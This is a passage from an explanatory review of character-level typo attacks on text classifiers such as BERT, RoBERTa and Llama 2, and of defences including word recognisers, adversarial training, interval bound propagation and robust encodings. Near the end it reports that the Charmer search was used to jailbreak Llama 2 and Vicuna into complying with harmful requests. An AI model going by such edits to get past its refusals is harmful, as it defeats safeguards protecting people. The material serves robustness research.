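| Keyboard | 54.3 / 34.9 | 57.7 / 32.4 | 60.1 / 36.6 | 80.0 / 75.0 | 75.3 / 70.3 | 77.5 / 74.4 | 78.8 / 76.8 |
| Any of the four | 45.8 / 24.6 | 41.0 / 15.8 | 47.0 / 20.2 | 67.0 / 55.0 | 68.0 / 58.5 | 73.0 / 67.5 | 75.0 / 68.0 |

Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy against single edits of one kind by between 3.8 points (additions) and 5.8 points (keyboard edits), but by only 1.2 points when the attacker could choose among additions, swaps, drops and keyboard edits. Noise training raised accuracy by about 4 points against swaps and about 3.5 against drops and keyboard edits, but lowered it by 2.6 points against additions and by 4.8 when the attacker could choose among all four. When the attacker could make two edits of any kind, both methods left BERT less accurate than it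 was without a defence.

Very small differences in these results are not reliable. One word-level network tested with After the Deadline scored 55.6% against additions and 55.8% against all four kinds of edit. A search over all four includes every addition, so the second score should not be higher than the first on the same sentences. Such inconsistencies are far too small to explain the gap between retraining and correction.

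Pruthi and colleagues observed that the retrained models had low error on their training data but failed when the attack misspelled words that were new to them. This is plausible, since the collection has 8,544 reviews and more than 16,000 different words, and the altered copies could have covered only a small part of the possible misspellings.

Their adversarial training was also a light version of the method, adding successful attacks in rounds instead of repeating the search at every training step. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou had attacked every batch, and their translator gained much more, although they tested it with the same one-step attack they used in training. The small gains for BERT are therefore stronger evidence against this recipe than against adversarial training in general.

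### Recognising the words before classifying them

The recogniser builds on a network that Sakaguchi and colleagues published in 2017. It represents a word $w$ with letters $w_1,\dots,w_l$ as

$$x_w=\Big[\,e(w_1)\,;\;\sum_{j=2}^{l-1}e(w_j)\,;\;e(w_l)\,\Big],$$

where $e(c)$ is a list of 66 numbers, one for each possible character, with a 1 for the character $c$ and 0 everywhere else. The first and last letters have their own places in the vector, and the middle part only counts the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same vector, and "dwnbeat" differs from "downbeat" only in its count of the letter "o".

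A recurrent network reads these vectors in both directions along the sentence, so it can use the neighbouring words as context. For each position, it picks a word from a vocabulary of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews in which they had applied one of the four edits to each word, with the original words as the correct answers. This training needs no sentiment labels, so a recogniser can learn from any text and then be used with several classifiers. It also provides a correct answer for every word, whereas retraining the classifier provides only one label per review. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the better protection to this more direct training signal.

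For rare or unfamiliar words, the network often outputs "unknown". They compared three ways to handle this:

- Pass-through hands the word to the classifier as it stands, including any typo.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews.
- The background fallback consults another recogniser, trained on 54,000 IMDB reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

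Pruthi and colleagues measured word recognition separately by applying a random edit to each word of at least four letters, except very common words. The spell checker After the Deadline got 11.2% of all words wrong. The recogniser got 10.2% wrong with pass-through, 10.6% with the neutral word and 6.9% with the background model. About 5% of the test words did not occur in the smaller training collection, so only a recogniser with a larger vocabulary could restore them. The larger recogniser alone got 8.7% wrong, which is why they kept the specialised one for common words.

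With the neutral fallback, BERT's accuracy after one edit of any kind rose from 45.8% to 75.0%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack, but accuracy on clean text fell by two points. Swaps became harmless because the recogniser's input does not record the order of the inner letters. With pass-through, swaps still lowered accuracy somewhat, because unknown words reached BERT with their typos. The spell checker After the Deadline, which had no training on this attack, reached 67.0% and had the best score against a single keyboard edit. This suggests that much of the improvement came from correcting the input at all, and less from the design of the recogniser.

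The neutral fallback helped some classifiers more than others. Under the same attack, it raised a character-level network's accuracy from 32.6% to 55.2%, but a word-level network's only from 58.6% to 63.2%, because the word-level network already treated most misspellings alike.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT on 200 pairs of sentences, asking it to decide whether the sentences in each pair had the same meaning. Two edits cut its accuracy from 89.0% to 31.0%. Pass-through raised it back to 81.5%, and the neutral word raised it to 82.5%. But the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced some correctly spelled names, which can matter a lot when comparing sentences. A fallback that works well for film reviews may therefore work badly for another task.

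### Why a low word error rate is not enough

The background model made the fewest mistakes, but the neutral word usually gave better protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure that they call sensitivity, which is the share of an attacker's edits that lead to different inputs for the classifier. For a sentence $s$ with altered versions $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$, it is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

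$W$ is the recogniser, $V$ turns its output into the classifier's tokens, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. To estimate the value, they picked one word at random in each sentence and applied every possible edit of a given kind to it.

Suppose an important word has 100 possible typos. Recogniser A corrects 95 and turns the other five into five different wrong words. Recogniser B corrects 90 and turns the other ten into "a". A has half the error rate of B, but it lets the attacker try five wrong words on the classifier, while B allows only one. The word error rate doesn't capture this difference because it averages over typos, and an attacker needs only one that works.

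The results for the three fallbacks fit this explanation. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are for one edit of any kind.

| Fallback | Word error rate | Sensitivity, word-level network | Accuracy, word-level network | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 11.3 | 63.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 13.1 | 59.6 | 14.7 | 73.0 |
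| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 63.2 | 11.3 | 75.0 |

Both classifiers were more accurate with less sensitive recognisers. With the word-level network, the most accurate recogniser gave the least protection. Pass-through ranked differently for the two classifiers because BERT splits each unknown string into its own pieces, while the word-level network maps all unknown strings to one token. However, the comparison covers only three fallbacks, all with fairly low error rates. Low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee a useful recogniser, since one that output "a" for every word would have the lowest possible sensitivity.

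The measure also works poorly for comparing kinds of edit. With the neutral fallback, sensitivity was 17.5% for swaps, which did not lower BERT's accuracy, and 0.8% for additions, which lowered it by ten points. Dividing by $n$ causes much of this. If all five swaps of an eight-letter word lead to the same output, the sensitivity is still one in five, or 20%. If its 182 possible additions lead to ten different outputs, the sensitivity is only about 5%, even though the attacker has ten inputs to choose from.

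### Ten attacks on RoBERTa

The recogniser was trained and tested on the same four kinds of edit. Users who want to evade a filter can make others, such as adding punctuation inside words or leaving out the vowels. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) collected ten such attacks into a benchmark called Zéroe and tested them on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text.

The attacks alter about 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and for some attacks this setting also controls how many characters change within a word. They need no access to the model and do not search for the worst edit. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on clean text was 90.41%, and guessing would score about 33%. The last two columns show accuracy at the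 80% setting after adversarial training, which here means fine-tuning on text altered by the attacks.

| Attack | Example | 20% of words | 80% of words | 80%, trained on this attack | 80%, trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all letters | tstkaac | 70.35 | 38.35 | 76.96 | 51.73 |
| Shuffle inner letters | aacttks | 67.70 | 51.55 | – | 68.54 |
| Insert symbols | at:ta:ck:s | 75.97 | 34.70 | 80.76 | 61.07 |
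| Remove vowels | ttcks | 72.24 | 41.00 | 84.16 | 66.60 |
| Cut the last letter | attack | 79.83 | 72.02 | 87.44 | 81.62 |
| Join words | attacksare | 86.08 | 69.14 | 86.42 | 62.83 |
| Keyboard typos | attaxks | 76.93 | 44.16 | 79.82 | 61.83 |
| Human typos | attacs | 78.43 | 56.31 | 84.06 | 67.40 |
| Similar sound | attaks | 87.40 | 82.80 | 89.19 | 85.34 |
| Similar look | āre | 53.07 | 34.37 | – | 40.22 |

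Look-alike characters and inserted symbols did the most harm at the heavy setting, where they reduced RoBERTa's performance almost to chance. Eger and Benz attribute this partly to characters missing from the model's vocabulary. These characters also split the text into more tokens, so the end of a long input can exceed the model's limit and be cut off.

The ranking, however, reflects the amount of change as well as its kind. Removing one letter per word changes far less text than inserting symbols between most letters, and the damage grew roughly in line with the number of changed characters. The sound-based attack looks mild partly because many of its replacements were identical to the original word.

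Training on the attack used in the test recovered most of the lost accuracy, but Eger and Benz call this an unrealistic upper bound because the defender would have to know the attack in advance. Training on the other nine attacks, which is closer to a defender's real situation, raised accuracy on keyboard typos from 44.16% to 61.83%. That is about half of the gain from training on keyboard typos themselves. It also lowered accuracy on joined words by six points.

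The results were worse when RoBERTa had to label each word with its part of speech. Heavy symbol insertion reduced its accuracy on this task from about 97% to 18.15%. Training on symbol insertion raised accuracy to 80.96%, but training on the other attacks raised it only to 19.44%. Against look-alike characters, even training on the same attack raised accuracy only from 22.44% to 31.38%.

Eger and Benz also trained on one attack at a time and tested on each of the others. On the inference task, training on keyboard typos raised accuracy on heavy human typos from 56.31% to 69.52%, slightly more than training on the mixture of nine attacks did. Training on joined words or on similar sounds gave no improvement. Belinkov and Bisk had found that keyboard noise didn't help with human errors, but they used a different model, task and language. In both experiments, training protected against other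 edits mainly when they resembled the training edits. Training a part-of-speech tagger on fully shuffled words, for instance, lowered its accuracy on moderate symbol insertion from 46.91% to 39.12%.

The average gains over all attacks, in percentage points, were:

| Adversarial training on | Part of speech | Inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack used in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
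| All the other attacks | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One different attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The column for toxic comments overstates the gain in robustness. Its score measures how well the model ranks abusive comments above others, and training on altered text also raised this score on clean comments, from 0.93 to about 0.96. Some of the gain therefore came from the model getting better at the task in general.

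### Correction as the accepted answer

Eger and Benz thought that a correction layer could probably fix many of RoBERTa's errors, although they wanted future models to cope without one. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) went further, stating in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that a simple spell-checker can defend a model against character attacks. They make this claim as background to their own attack on whole words and give no measurements to support it. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021), likewise describes character attacks as easy to defend against with spell-checking and proofreading.

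*NeuSpell* (2020), which presents a toolkit of ten spelling correctors, repeated the sentiment test by Pruthi and colleagues with a stronger corrector and improved on their recognisers in most cases. Jones and colleagues had meanwhile developed robust encodings, which map similarly spelled words to the same code before classification. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, character attacks lost relevance because these two defences were strong.

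Meng and Wattenhofer also argue that people easily notice misspellings, but this depends on the word and the time available. When Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence, the participants noticed a single typo in the most influential word in only about 16 of 100 sentences.

*BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) raised doubts about correction itself. It ran the recogniser on 400 sentences altered with slightly modified Zéroe attacks and counted the character edits still needed to recover the original sentence. With keyboard typos in about 30% of the words, the recogniser left 5.89 edits on average, compared with 2.80 for a plain dictionary-based spell-checker. After vowel removal, both left about 9.5. The recogniser did clearly better only when letters were shuffled inside words, leaving 7.04 edits against 9.26. It also introduced more errors into clean sentences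 than the spell-checker did. The recogniser had trained on keyboard typos, and its poor result on them may be partly because recognisers depend on the vocabulary of their training text.

Keller and colleagues proposed a corrector that needs no training on typos. It lists dictionary words within a small edit distance and uses BERT to choose the one that fits the context. It left 1.96 edits after keyboard typos, but took about eight seconds per sentence, compared with a tenth of a second for the recogniser. Their test measured restored spelling rather than classifier accuracy, and a classifier can often label a partly garbled sentence correctly. The test therefore shows that the recogniser corrects unfamiliar errors badly, but not how often an attacker could exploit them.

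Pruthi and colleagues' good results also depended on limits on where the attacker could edit. The attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, and the recogniser encodes each of those letters separately from the rest. The attacker also could not add or remove spaces. The recogniser produces one word for each word it receives, so it cannot separate two that have run together. Given "Two large dogs runningin some grass", it returned "runningin" unchanged. In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed that relaxing even one such restriction could defeat correction.

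## The first guarantees, 2019–2020

Researchers had judged retrained models and spelling correctors mainly by attacking them. In 2019 Huang and colleagues instead calculated limits on a classifier's possible outputs under a given set of typos. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case within those limits, no typo in the set can change the prediction. They believed this was the first formal verification of neural networks for language, although Jia and colleagues applied the same technique to word substitutions at about the same time.

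### Passing ranges through a network

The technique, interval bound propagation, came from image recognition. It replaces every number in a network with a range that must contain it, and works out the ranges layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint $\mu$ and its half-width $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ then gives

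$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weights without their minus signs. The half-widths only ever add up, because the worst case for an output pushes every input in the harmful direction. Most of these networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so a range from $l$ to $u$ becomes a range from $\max(0,l)$ to $\max(0,u)$.

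Suppose a network takes two inputs, $x_1$ between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The midpoints are 2 and 1, and both half-widths are 1. The first layer computes $a=x_1+x_2$ and $b=x_1-x_2$. The range for $a$ has midpoint 3 and half-width 2, so it runs from 1 to 5. The range for $b$ has midpoint 1 and half-width 2, so it runs from −1 to 3, and the ReLU cuts it to 0 to 3. If the final score is $a-b+1$, it lies between $1-3+1=-1$ and $5-0+1=6$. If a positive score means a favourable review, the method cannot rule out a change of label.

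The true score never falls below 1. The calculated minimum combines the smallest $a$, which requires $x_1=1$, with the largest $b$, which requires $x_1=3$, because the ranges don't capture that $a$ and $b$ both depend on $x_1$. Halving the width of the two input ranges gives $a$ between 2 and 4, $b$ between 0 and 2, and a score between 1 and 5, so the proof succeeds.

A real classifier has one score per label. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. For an ordinary network, the ranges are usually far too wide for this, so Huang and colleagues trained networks to keep them narrow. Their loss is

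$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $y$ is the correct label and $z$ contains the scores for the unaltered text. The worst-case scores $\hat z$ take the lower limit for the correct label and the upper limit for all the others. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually falls to 0.25.

Gowal and colleagues had found that image classifiers adapt surprisingly well to such training. On handwritten digits, the best earlier method left 3.67% of test images without a proof of the correct label. Their method reduced this to 2.23%, although the earlier methods used more elaborate bounds.

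### Why a box does not fit typos

A range for each pixel exactly describes the small changes in an image attack, but a typo changes one character completely and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a text has two characters, each represented by the number 0, and a single typo changes one of them to 1, giving (1, 0) or (0, 1). If each number can range from 0 to 1, the resulting box also includes (1, 1), where both characters have changed. A classifier with the score $1.5-x_1-x_2$ scores 0.5 after either typo, but its minimum over the box is −0.5, so the proof that the score stays positive fails. For a text of 100 characters, the box includes the version with all 100 replaced. If any character may replace any other, then, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, the box contains every text of that length. A proof would require the classifier to give all of them the same label.

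Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape called a simplex, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the original text and every version with one substitution. In the example, it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear score always reaches its minimum over such a shape at a corner. Here the minimum is 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

For up to $\delta$ typos, they stretch the simplex away from the original text. If $x_0$ is the original and $p$ is a version with one substitution, the new corner is

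$$x_0+\delta\,(p-x_0).$$

With $\delta=2$, the corners in the example move to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the double typo (1, 1) lies halfway between them. The stretched simplex has no more corners than the first one, however many typos it covers. But it includes points that represent no text, such as (2, 0), and these make the bound looser as $\delta$ grows.

The method runs each corner through the first part of the network, records the smallest and largest value of every output, and uses ranges from there on. In Huang and colleagues' equations, the switch to ranges comes after the first layer and its ReLU. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who adapted the method in 2025, say it comes one step later, after pooling, which averages the outputs over all positions in the text.

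Averaging each altered text before setting the ranges makes them much tighter. Suppose a typo can change an output by 1 at its own position, in a text with 100 positions. If the ranges were set before pooling, all 100 positions could change at once, so the average could move by 1. Averaging first limits the change from one typo to 0.01. The resulting ranges are valid for a single typo, because the method has run every allowed text. Several typos need a further argument, because the reasoning about corners covers a linear step and its ReLU but not an average of many ReLU outputs. The accuracies in the next table do not depend on that argument, because Huang and colleagues obtained them by attacking or by trying every variant.

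### Four ways of training, checked exhaustively

The networks for film reviews (SST) read single characters and had one convolutional layer with 100 filters, each five characters wide, followed by pooling and a linear layer. The networks for news items (AG News) had filters ten characters wide and two more layers. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives. Augmented training added random typos from the permitted set, adversarial training used HotFlip to search for harmful typos at every step, and verified training used the loss on worst-case scores. The team then ran HotFlip against each network and measured robust accuracy by trying every allowed combination of typos.

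| Data and typos allowed | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, up to 3 | Augmented | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| SST, up to 3 | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, up to 3 | Verified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| AG News, up to 2 | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News, up to 2 | Augmented | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
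| AG News, up to 2 | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, up to 2 | Verified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST, adversarial training looked slightly better than verified training until an exhaustive check of every allowed typo lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 25.8%. The network had learned to resist HotFlip but remained vulnerable to typos that HotFlip did not find. One of these, which changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", switched the network's prediction from negative to positive. Verified training kept almost all of its accuracy under the exhaustive check, but its accuracy without typos was 5.6 points lower than that of ordinary training.

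The differences on AG News were smaller. The attacker could make only two typos instead of three. The longest news item also offered 722 possible substitutions, compared with 206 for the longest review, so each typo probably had less influence on the average over the text. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy by one point, and its robust accuracy was only 5.5 points below that of verified training.

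Huang and colleagues also ran the SST comparison with synonyms instead of typos. Each sentence had at most 5,136 variants, compared with up to 1,436,026 with three typos. Adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 74.6%, close to the 76.5% for verified training. It fell furthest behind verified training when there were the most variants that its search could miss.

Exhaustive checking was feasible only because the threat model was so small. It required too much computation at four typos on SST and at three on AG News. Interval bound propagation runs each single substitution through the first part of the network, then makes only two passes through the later layers, one for the lower limits and one for the upper, however many typos are allowed. The first step took at most 206 or 722 short runs in these experiments, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that it can take tens of thousands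 for long texts and large alphabets.

For the network with verified training on AG News, the share of texts that the method could prove safe was very close to the true robust accuracy. It could prove few texts safe for networks trained in other ways, partly because an allowed replacement can have a very different vector from the original, so the corners of the simplex lie far apart. In the synonym experiments, adjusting the vectors to bring synonyms closer together increased the number of texts proved safe by up to 33.2% for an ordinary network.

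The guarantee covers up to a stated number of substitutions, each replacing a character with its one permitted neighbour on an American keyboard. The letter "e" is next to both "w" and "r", so if its permitted replacement is "r", the proof for "seen" covers "sern" but not "sewn". The guarantee doesn't cover insertions, deletions or swaps of neighbouring letters. The ranges can only be computed for a fixed number of inputs, and an insertion or deletion changes the length of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later adapted the method to insertions and deletions, but only for a single edit.

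Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, combined ranges with search to train against a wider set of edits. Users write rules for the allowed edits and set a limit for each. One rule might swap two neighbouring vowels and another replace "nice" with a synonym, so "This house is nice" can become "This huose is enjoyable". Training searches for the most harmful variants under some rules, including any that change the length of the text, then calculates ranges around those variants for the remaining rules. The loss can lie above or below the true worst case, so training does not prove robustness to the full set of edits. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy by trying all the variants.

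### The limit on depth

Verified training worked on networks with very few layers. The half-widths of the ranges add up at every linear layer, even where the real effects would cancel out, so the ranges widen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the technique gave no usable result on BERT against word substitutions, because the ranges grew exponentially with depth until they were too loose to prove anything.

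Jones and colleagues point to two further obstacles in BERT. A typo can change the number of word pieces a word is split into. BERT's activation function also sometimes falls as its input rises, so the simple rule for a ReLU does not apply.

In 2021 Singh, Kumar and colleagues described the earlier bounds for simplexes as fairly loose in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*. To tighten them, they carried a simplex through the later layers instead of switching to ranges alone. They tested this on a classifier that identifies a dish from a photograph and a recipe, and allowed the recipe to change in any way. Verified accuracy rose by up to 25% for the same computing time. But the classifier represented the recipe as an average of its word vectors, which is much simpler than how BERT processes text.

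### One code for words that typos can confuse

Jones and colleagues developed robust encodings, a method that replaces every word with a code before passing the text to the classifier. Words that typos can turn into the same string tend to share a code, and so do their misspellings. The classifier receives only codes, so two texts with the same codes always get the same label. Checking a text only requires listing every code sequence that the allowed typos can produce and running the classifier on each. Because the check doesn't analyse calculations inside the network, the classifier can be of any kind, including BERT.

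The attacker may make one typo in each word by inserting a lowercase letter, deleting a character, substituting a letter or swapping two neighbouring characters. The first and last characters cannot change. "The movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable", one of 431,842,320 permitted versions. An SST review has about $10^{97}$ permitted versions on average. If the attacker may alter at most two words, as in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, that number falls to about five million.

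Jones and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a vocabulary of five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Both "at" and "aunt" can become "aut", the first by inserting a letter and the second by deleting one. Similarly, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", "abet" and "about" can both become "abot", and "about" and "abrupt" can both become "abrut". If "at" and "aunt" have different codes, "aut" cannot have the right code for both. The method gives such a string the code of the most frequent word it could have come from.

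Putting "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt" in one group makes every typo harmless, but the classifier can no longer tell the words apart. Giving each word its own code keeps them distinct but leaves the attacker several codes to choose from. A compromise is to put the first three words in one group and the last two in another. Typos of "at" and "aunt" then always get the first code, and typos of "about" and "abrupt" always get the second. Only "abet" can end up with either, since its typo "abot" gets the code of the more common "about". If a text contains "abet" once and all its other words have codes that no typo can change, it has two possible code sequences, so two runs of the classifier cover every permitted misspelling.

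Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability and fidelity. Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few different codes. It depends on the average

$$\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B_\pi(w)|,$$

where $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of the word $w$, and $|B_\pi(w)|$ is the number of codes that $w$ and its typos can receive. Fidelity is high when frequent words keep separate codes. The loss of fidelity is

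$$\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2 .$$

Here $v_w$ is a list of numbers with a 1 for the word $w$ and 0 for all other words, and $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the average of these lists over the words in the same group, weighted by frequency. Grouping two frequent words does a lot of harm, but grouping a rare word with a frequent one does little, because the classifier will treat their shared code much as it would treat the frequent word.

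Suppose the five words have frequencies of 50% for "at", 40% for "about", 5% for "aunt", 4% for "abrupt" and 1% for "abet". The combined penalty below, where lower is better, gives fidelity a weight of 0.3 and stability a weight of 0.7, as Jones and colleagues did in their experiments.

| Grouping | Average number of codes | Loss of fidelity | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
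| Two groups | 1.01 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Every word separate | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

They tried two ways of grouping the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English that also had an entry in a standard set of word vectors. The connected-component method links any two words that share a typo and puts all words joined by a chain of links into one group. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but both share one with "abet", so all three get the same code. This method maximizes stability but ignores fidelity. The agglomerative method starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves the combined score, until no merger improves it.

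They encoded each group as its most frequent word so that BERT could use what it had learned from ordinary text. With the two groups in the example, BERT would receive "at" wherever the text has "aunt". They then fine-tuned BERT on the encoded text.

### What the encodings achieved

Jones and colleagues tested the encodings on six tasks, including SST, natural language inference and several other tasks that compare two sentences. They could not calculate robust accuracy for systems without encodings, so they tested those systems with a beam search that tried only a few typos per word. The typo corrector in the table is Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser with the neutral fallback.

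| System with BERT | SST, clean | SST, under attack | SST, robust | Six tasks, clean | Six tasks, under attack | Six tasks, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.8% | 8.7% | – | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Random typos added in training | 92.2% | 17.1% | – | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Typo corrector | 89.6% | 53.2% | – | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Connected-component codes | 80.6% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
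| Agglomerative codes | 83.1% | 82.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The agglomerative codes' average robust accuracy was 36 points higher than the typo corrector's accuracy against a weak attack. The true gap must be at least as large, because a weak attack gives only an upper bound on the corrector's robust accuracy.

The encoding lowered clean accuracy by about ten points on average, but the drop varied greatly between tasks. When the task was to recognise pairs of questions with the same meaning, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 85.0%, and robust accuracy was 81.4%. On MNLI, a large collection for natural language inference, clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%, and robust accuracy was 62.8%. On RTE, a smaller inference task with two possible answers, robust accuracy was 49.8%, about the same as guessing. A film review often contains several words that point to the same verdict,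 while an inference can depend on a single word that the encoding has merged with another.

The exact check was feasible because huge numbers of misspellings mapped to the same codes. With agglomerative codes, 66% of SST reviews and 25% of RTE texts had only one possible code sequence. Texts with more than 10,000 sequences, 0.009% of the total, counted as failures. Increasing the weight on fidelity raised clean accuracy but widened the gap between clean and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

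Limiting the attacker to a few words would not have changed the results much. On every task, at least one attack that altered only four words reduced accuracy as much as altering every word did.

The encodings treat each word separately, although the surrounding words often make a typo easy to resolve. A corrector that uses context could in principle preserve more information, but a typo in one word could then change the corrector's output for other words, and an exact check would again have to go through every possible misspelling of the whole text. The encodings need to be built only once for all tasks, whereas verified training must be repeated for each.

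The method loses almost no accuracy under a different threat model, in which the attacker may freely rearrange the inner letters of every word. Words are grouped by their first letter, last letter and alphabetically sorted inner letters, so no such rearrangement can change a word's group. Average accuracy over the six tasks was 81.4%, both on clean text and under every permitted rearrangement, while a beam search for harmful rearrangements reduced undefended BERT to 15.7%. This defence required a separate set of codes, and its guarantee covers only rearrangements.

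### Two guarantees that do not overlap neatly

Jones and colleagues present their 80.7% on SST as an improvement on the 74.9% of Huang and colleagues. The 74.9% is the accuracy of the adversarially trained network under HotFlip, while verified training had a robust accuracy of 73.1%. Jones and colleagues also used BERT, which is far more accurate on clean text than the small convolutional network used by Huang and colleagues.

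The two threat models also differ, and each allows typos that the other excludes. Verified training covers keyboard substitutions in the first letter of a word, such as "tour" for "your", and allows all three typos to fall in the same word. The encodings cover insertions, deletions, swaps and substitutions by any letter, in every word at once, but allow only one typo per word and none in its first or last character. They also assume that the spaces between words are unchanged. Their guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who adds a space or makes two typos in one word, and attacks published in 2024 exploited that gap.

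## Stronger attacks bring the old errors back, 2024

Robust encodings protect only against the typos on their list, and the word recogniser had been tested only against attacks with much the same limits. In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both with Charmer, which can change any character in a sentence, including the spaces. On SST, it made the defended classifiers mislabel every review they had previously labelled correctly. The researchers then lifted the earlier restrictions one at a time and also trained BERT against Charmer, which showed fairly precisely why the errors had come back.

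### A search over single edits

Charmer builds an attack one edit at a time. An average SST sentence has about 214 slots for an edit, and the SST texts contain 55 different characters. Trying every single edit would take about 12,000 runs of the classifier, so Charmer first looks for the slots that matter most. It puts a space into each slot in turn, or deletes the space if the slot already holds one, and calculates

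$$L(S')=\max_{c\neq y} f_c(S')-f_y(S'),$$

where $S'$ is the altered sentence, $y$ is the correct label and $f_c$ is the classifier's score for label $c$. A positive value means that a wrong label has the highest score.

Charmer keeps the 20 slots with the highest values. In each slot, it tries a deletion and every character of the alphabet, then keeps the sentence with the highest loss. If the label hasn't changed, it ranks all the slots of the edited sentence again and adds another edit, up to ten edits, or 20 for long news items. Each edit takes about 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 model runs on an average SST sentence.

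The search never undoes an edit, so it can miss two edits that only work together. Trying only 20 slots seems to lose little. For attacks limited to one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could compare this with trying every slot, and going beyond 20 raised the success rate only slightly. Choosing the slots at random worked much worse.

### BERT and Llama 2 without a defence

The table gives attack success rates in per cent and, for Charmer, the average number of edits. It includes the attack by Pruthi and colleagues on the same BERT models for comparison. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. In tasks with two texts, the attacks edited only one.

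| Task | Charmer on BERT | Edits | Pruthi and colleagues' attack on BERT | Charmer on Llama 2 | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 100.00 | 1.47 | 90.94 | 95.47 | 2.55 |
| MNLI | 100.00 | 1.14 | 57.62 | – | – |
| QNLI | 97.68 | 1.94 | 17.70 | 93.51 | 2.40 |
| RTE | 97.01 | 1.55 | 62.19 | 97.10 | 1.68 |
| AG News | 98.51 | 3.68 | 90.02 | – | – |

Charmer changed almost all of BERT's correct answers on QNLI, with about two edits each. Testing with the older attack alone would have made BERT seem fairly robust. Many of Charmer's edits inserted punctuation, such as a dollar sign in the middle of "force".

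Llama 2-Chat is a chat model that Meta released in 2023, and the tests used its seven-billion-parameter version. Abad Rocamora and colleagues asked it questions such as "Is the given review positive or negative?" and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Running the model took a lot of computation, so they used a faster search that tried characters in only one slot per edit, chosen from within the ten most influential tokens. A fuller search would probably have done at least as well. These results come from models from 2018 and 2023, and are weak evidence of how current systems handle typos.

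Charmer also needs the scores of the model it attacks. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues created altered texts with one model and tested them on another, the success rate never exceeded 55.48%, or 9.77% on AG News. An attacker who can't query the target many times is much weaker than the table suggests.

They also used Charmer to make chat models answer harmful requests, by searching for edits that made the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. Across 50 requests, Charmer succeeded against Llama 2 94% of the time, with an average of 28 edits. An earlier attack, GCG, succeeded 86% of the time with about 77 edits. Twenty-eight edits to a short request are far more than a typo, but Charmer needed an average of only 3.44 against Vicuna, another chat model from 2023.

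### Lifting the restrictions one at a time

For the defence tests, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their own copies of the two defences, using the version of each that had given the best protection. They summarised the earlier restrictions in five rules:

- The attacker may edit each word only once.
- The first character of a word must stay the same.
- The last character of a word must stay the same.
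- Words with fewer than four characters must stay the same.
- Edits may involve only lowercase English letters.

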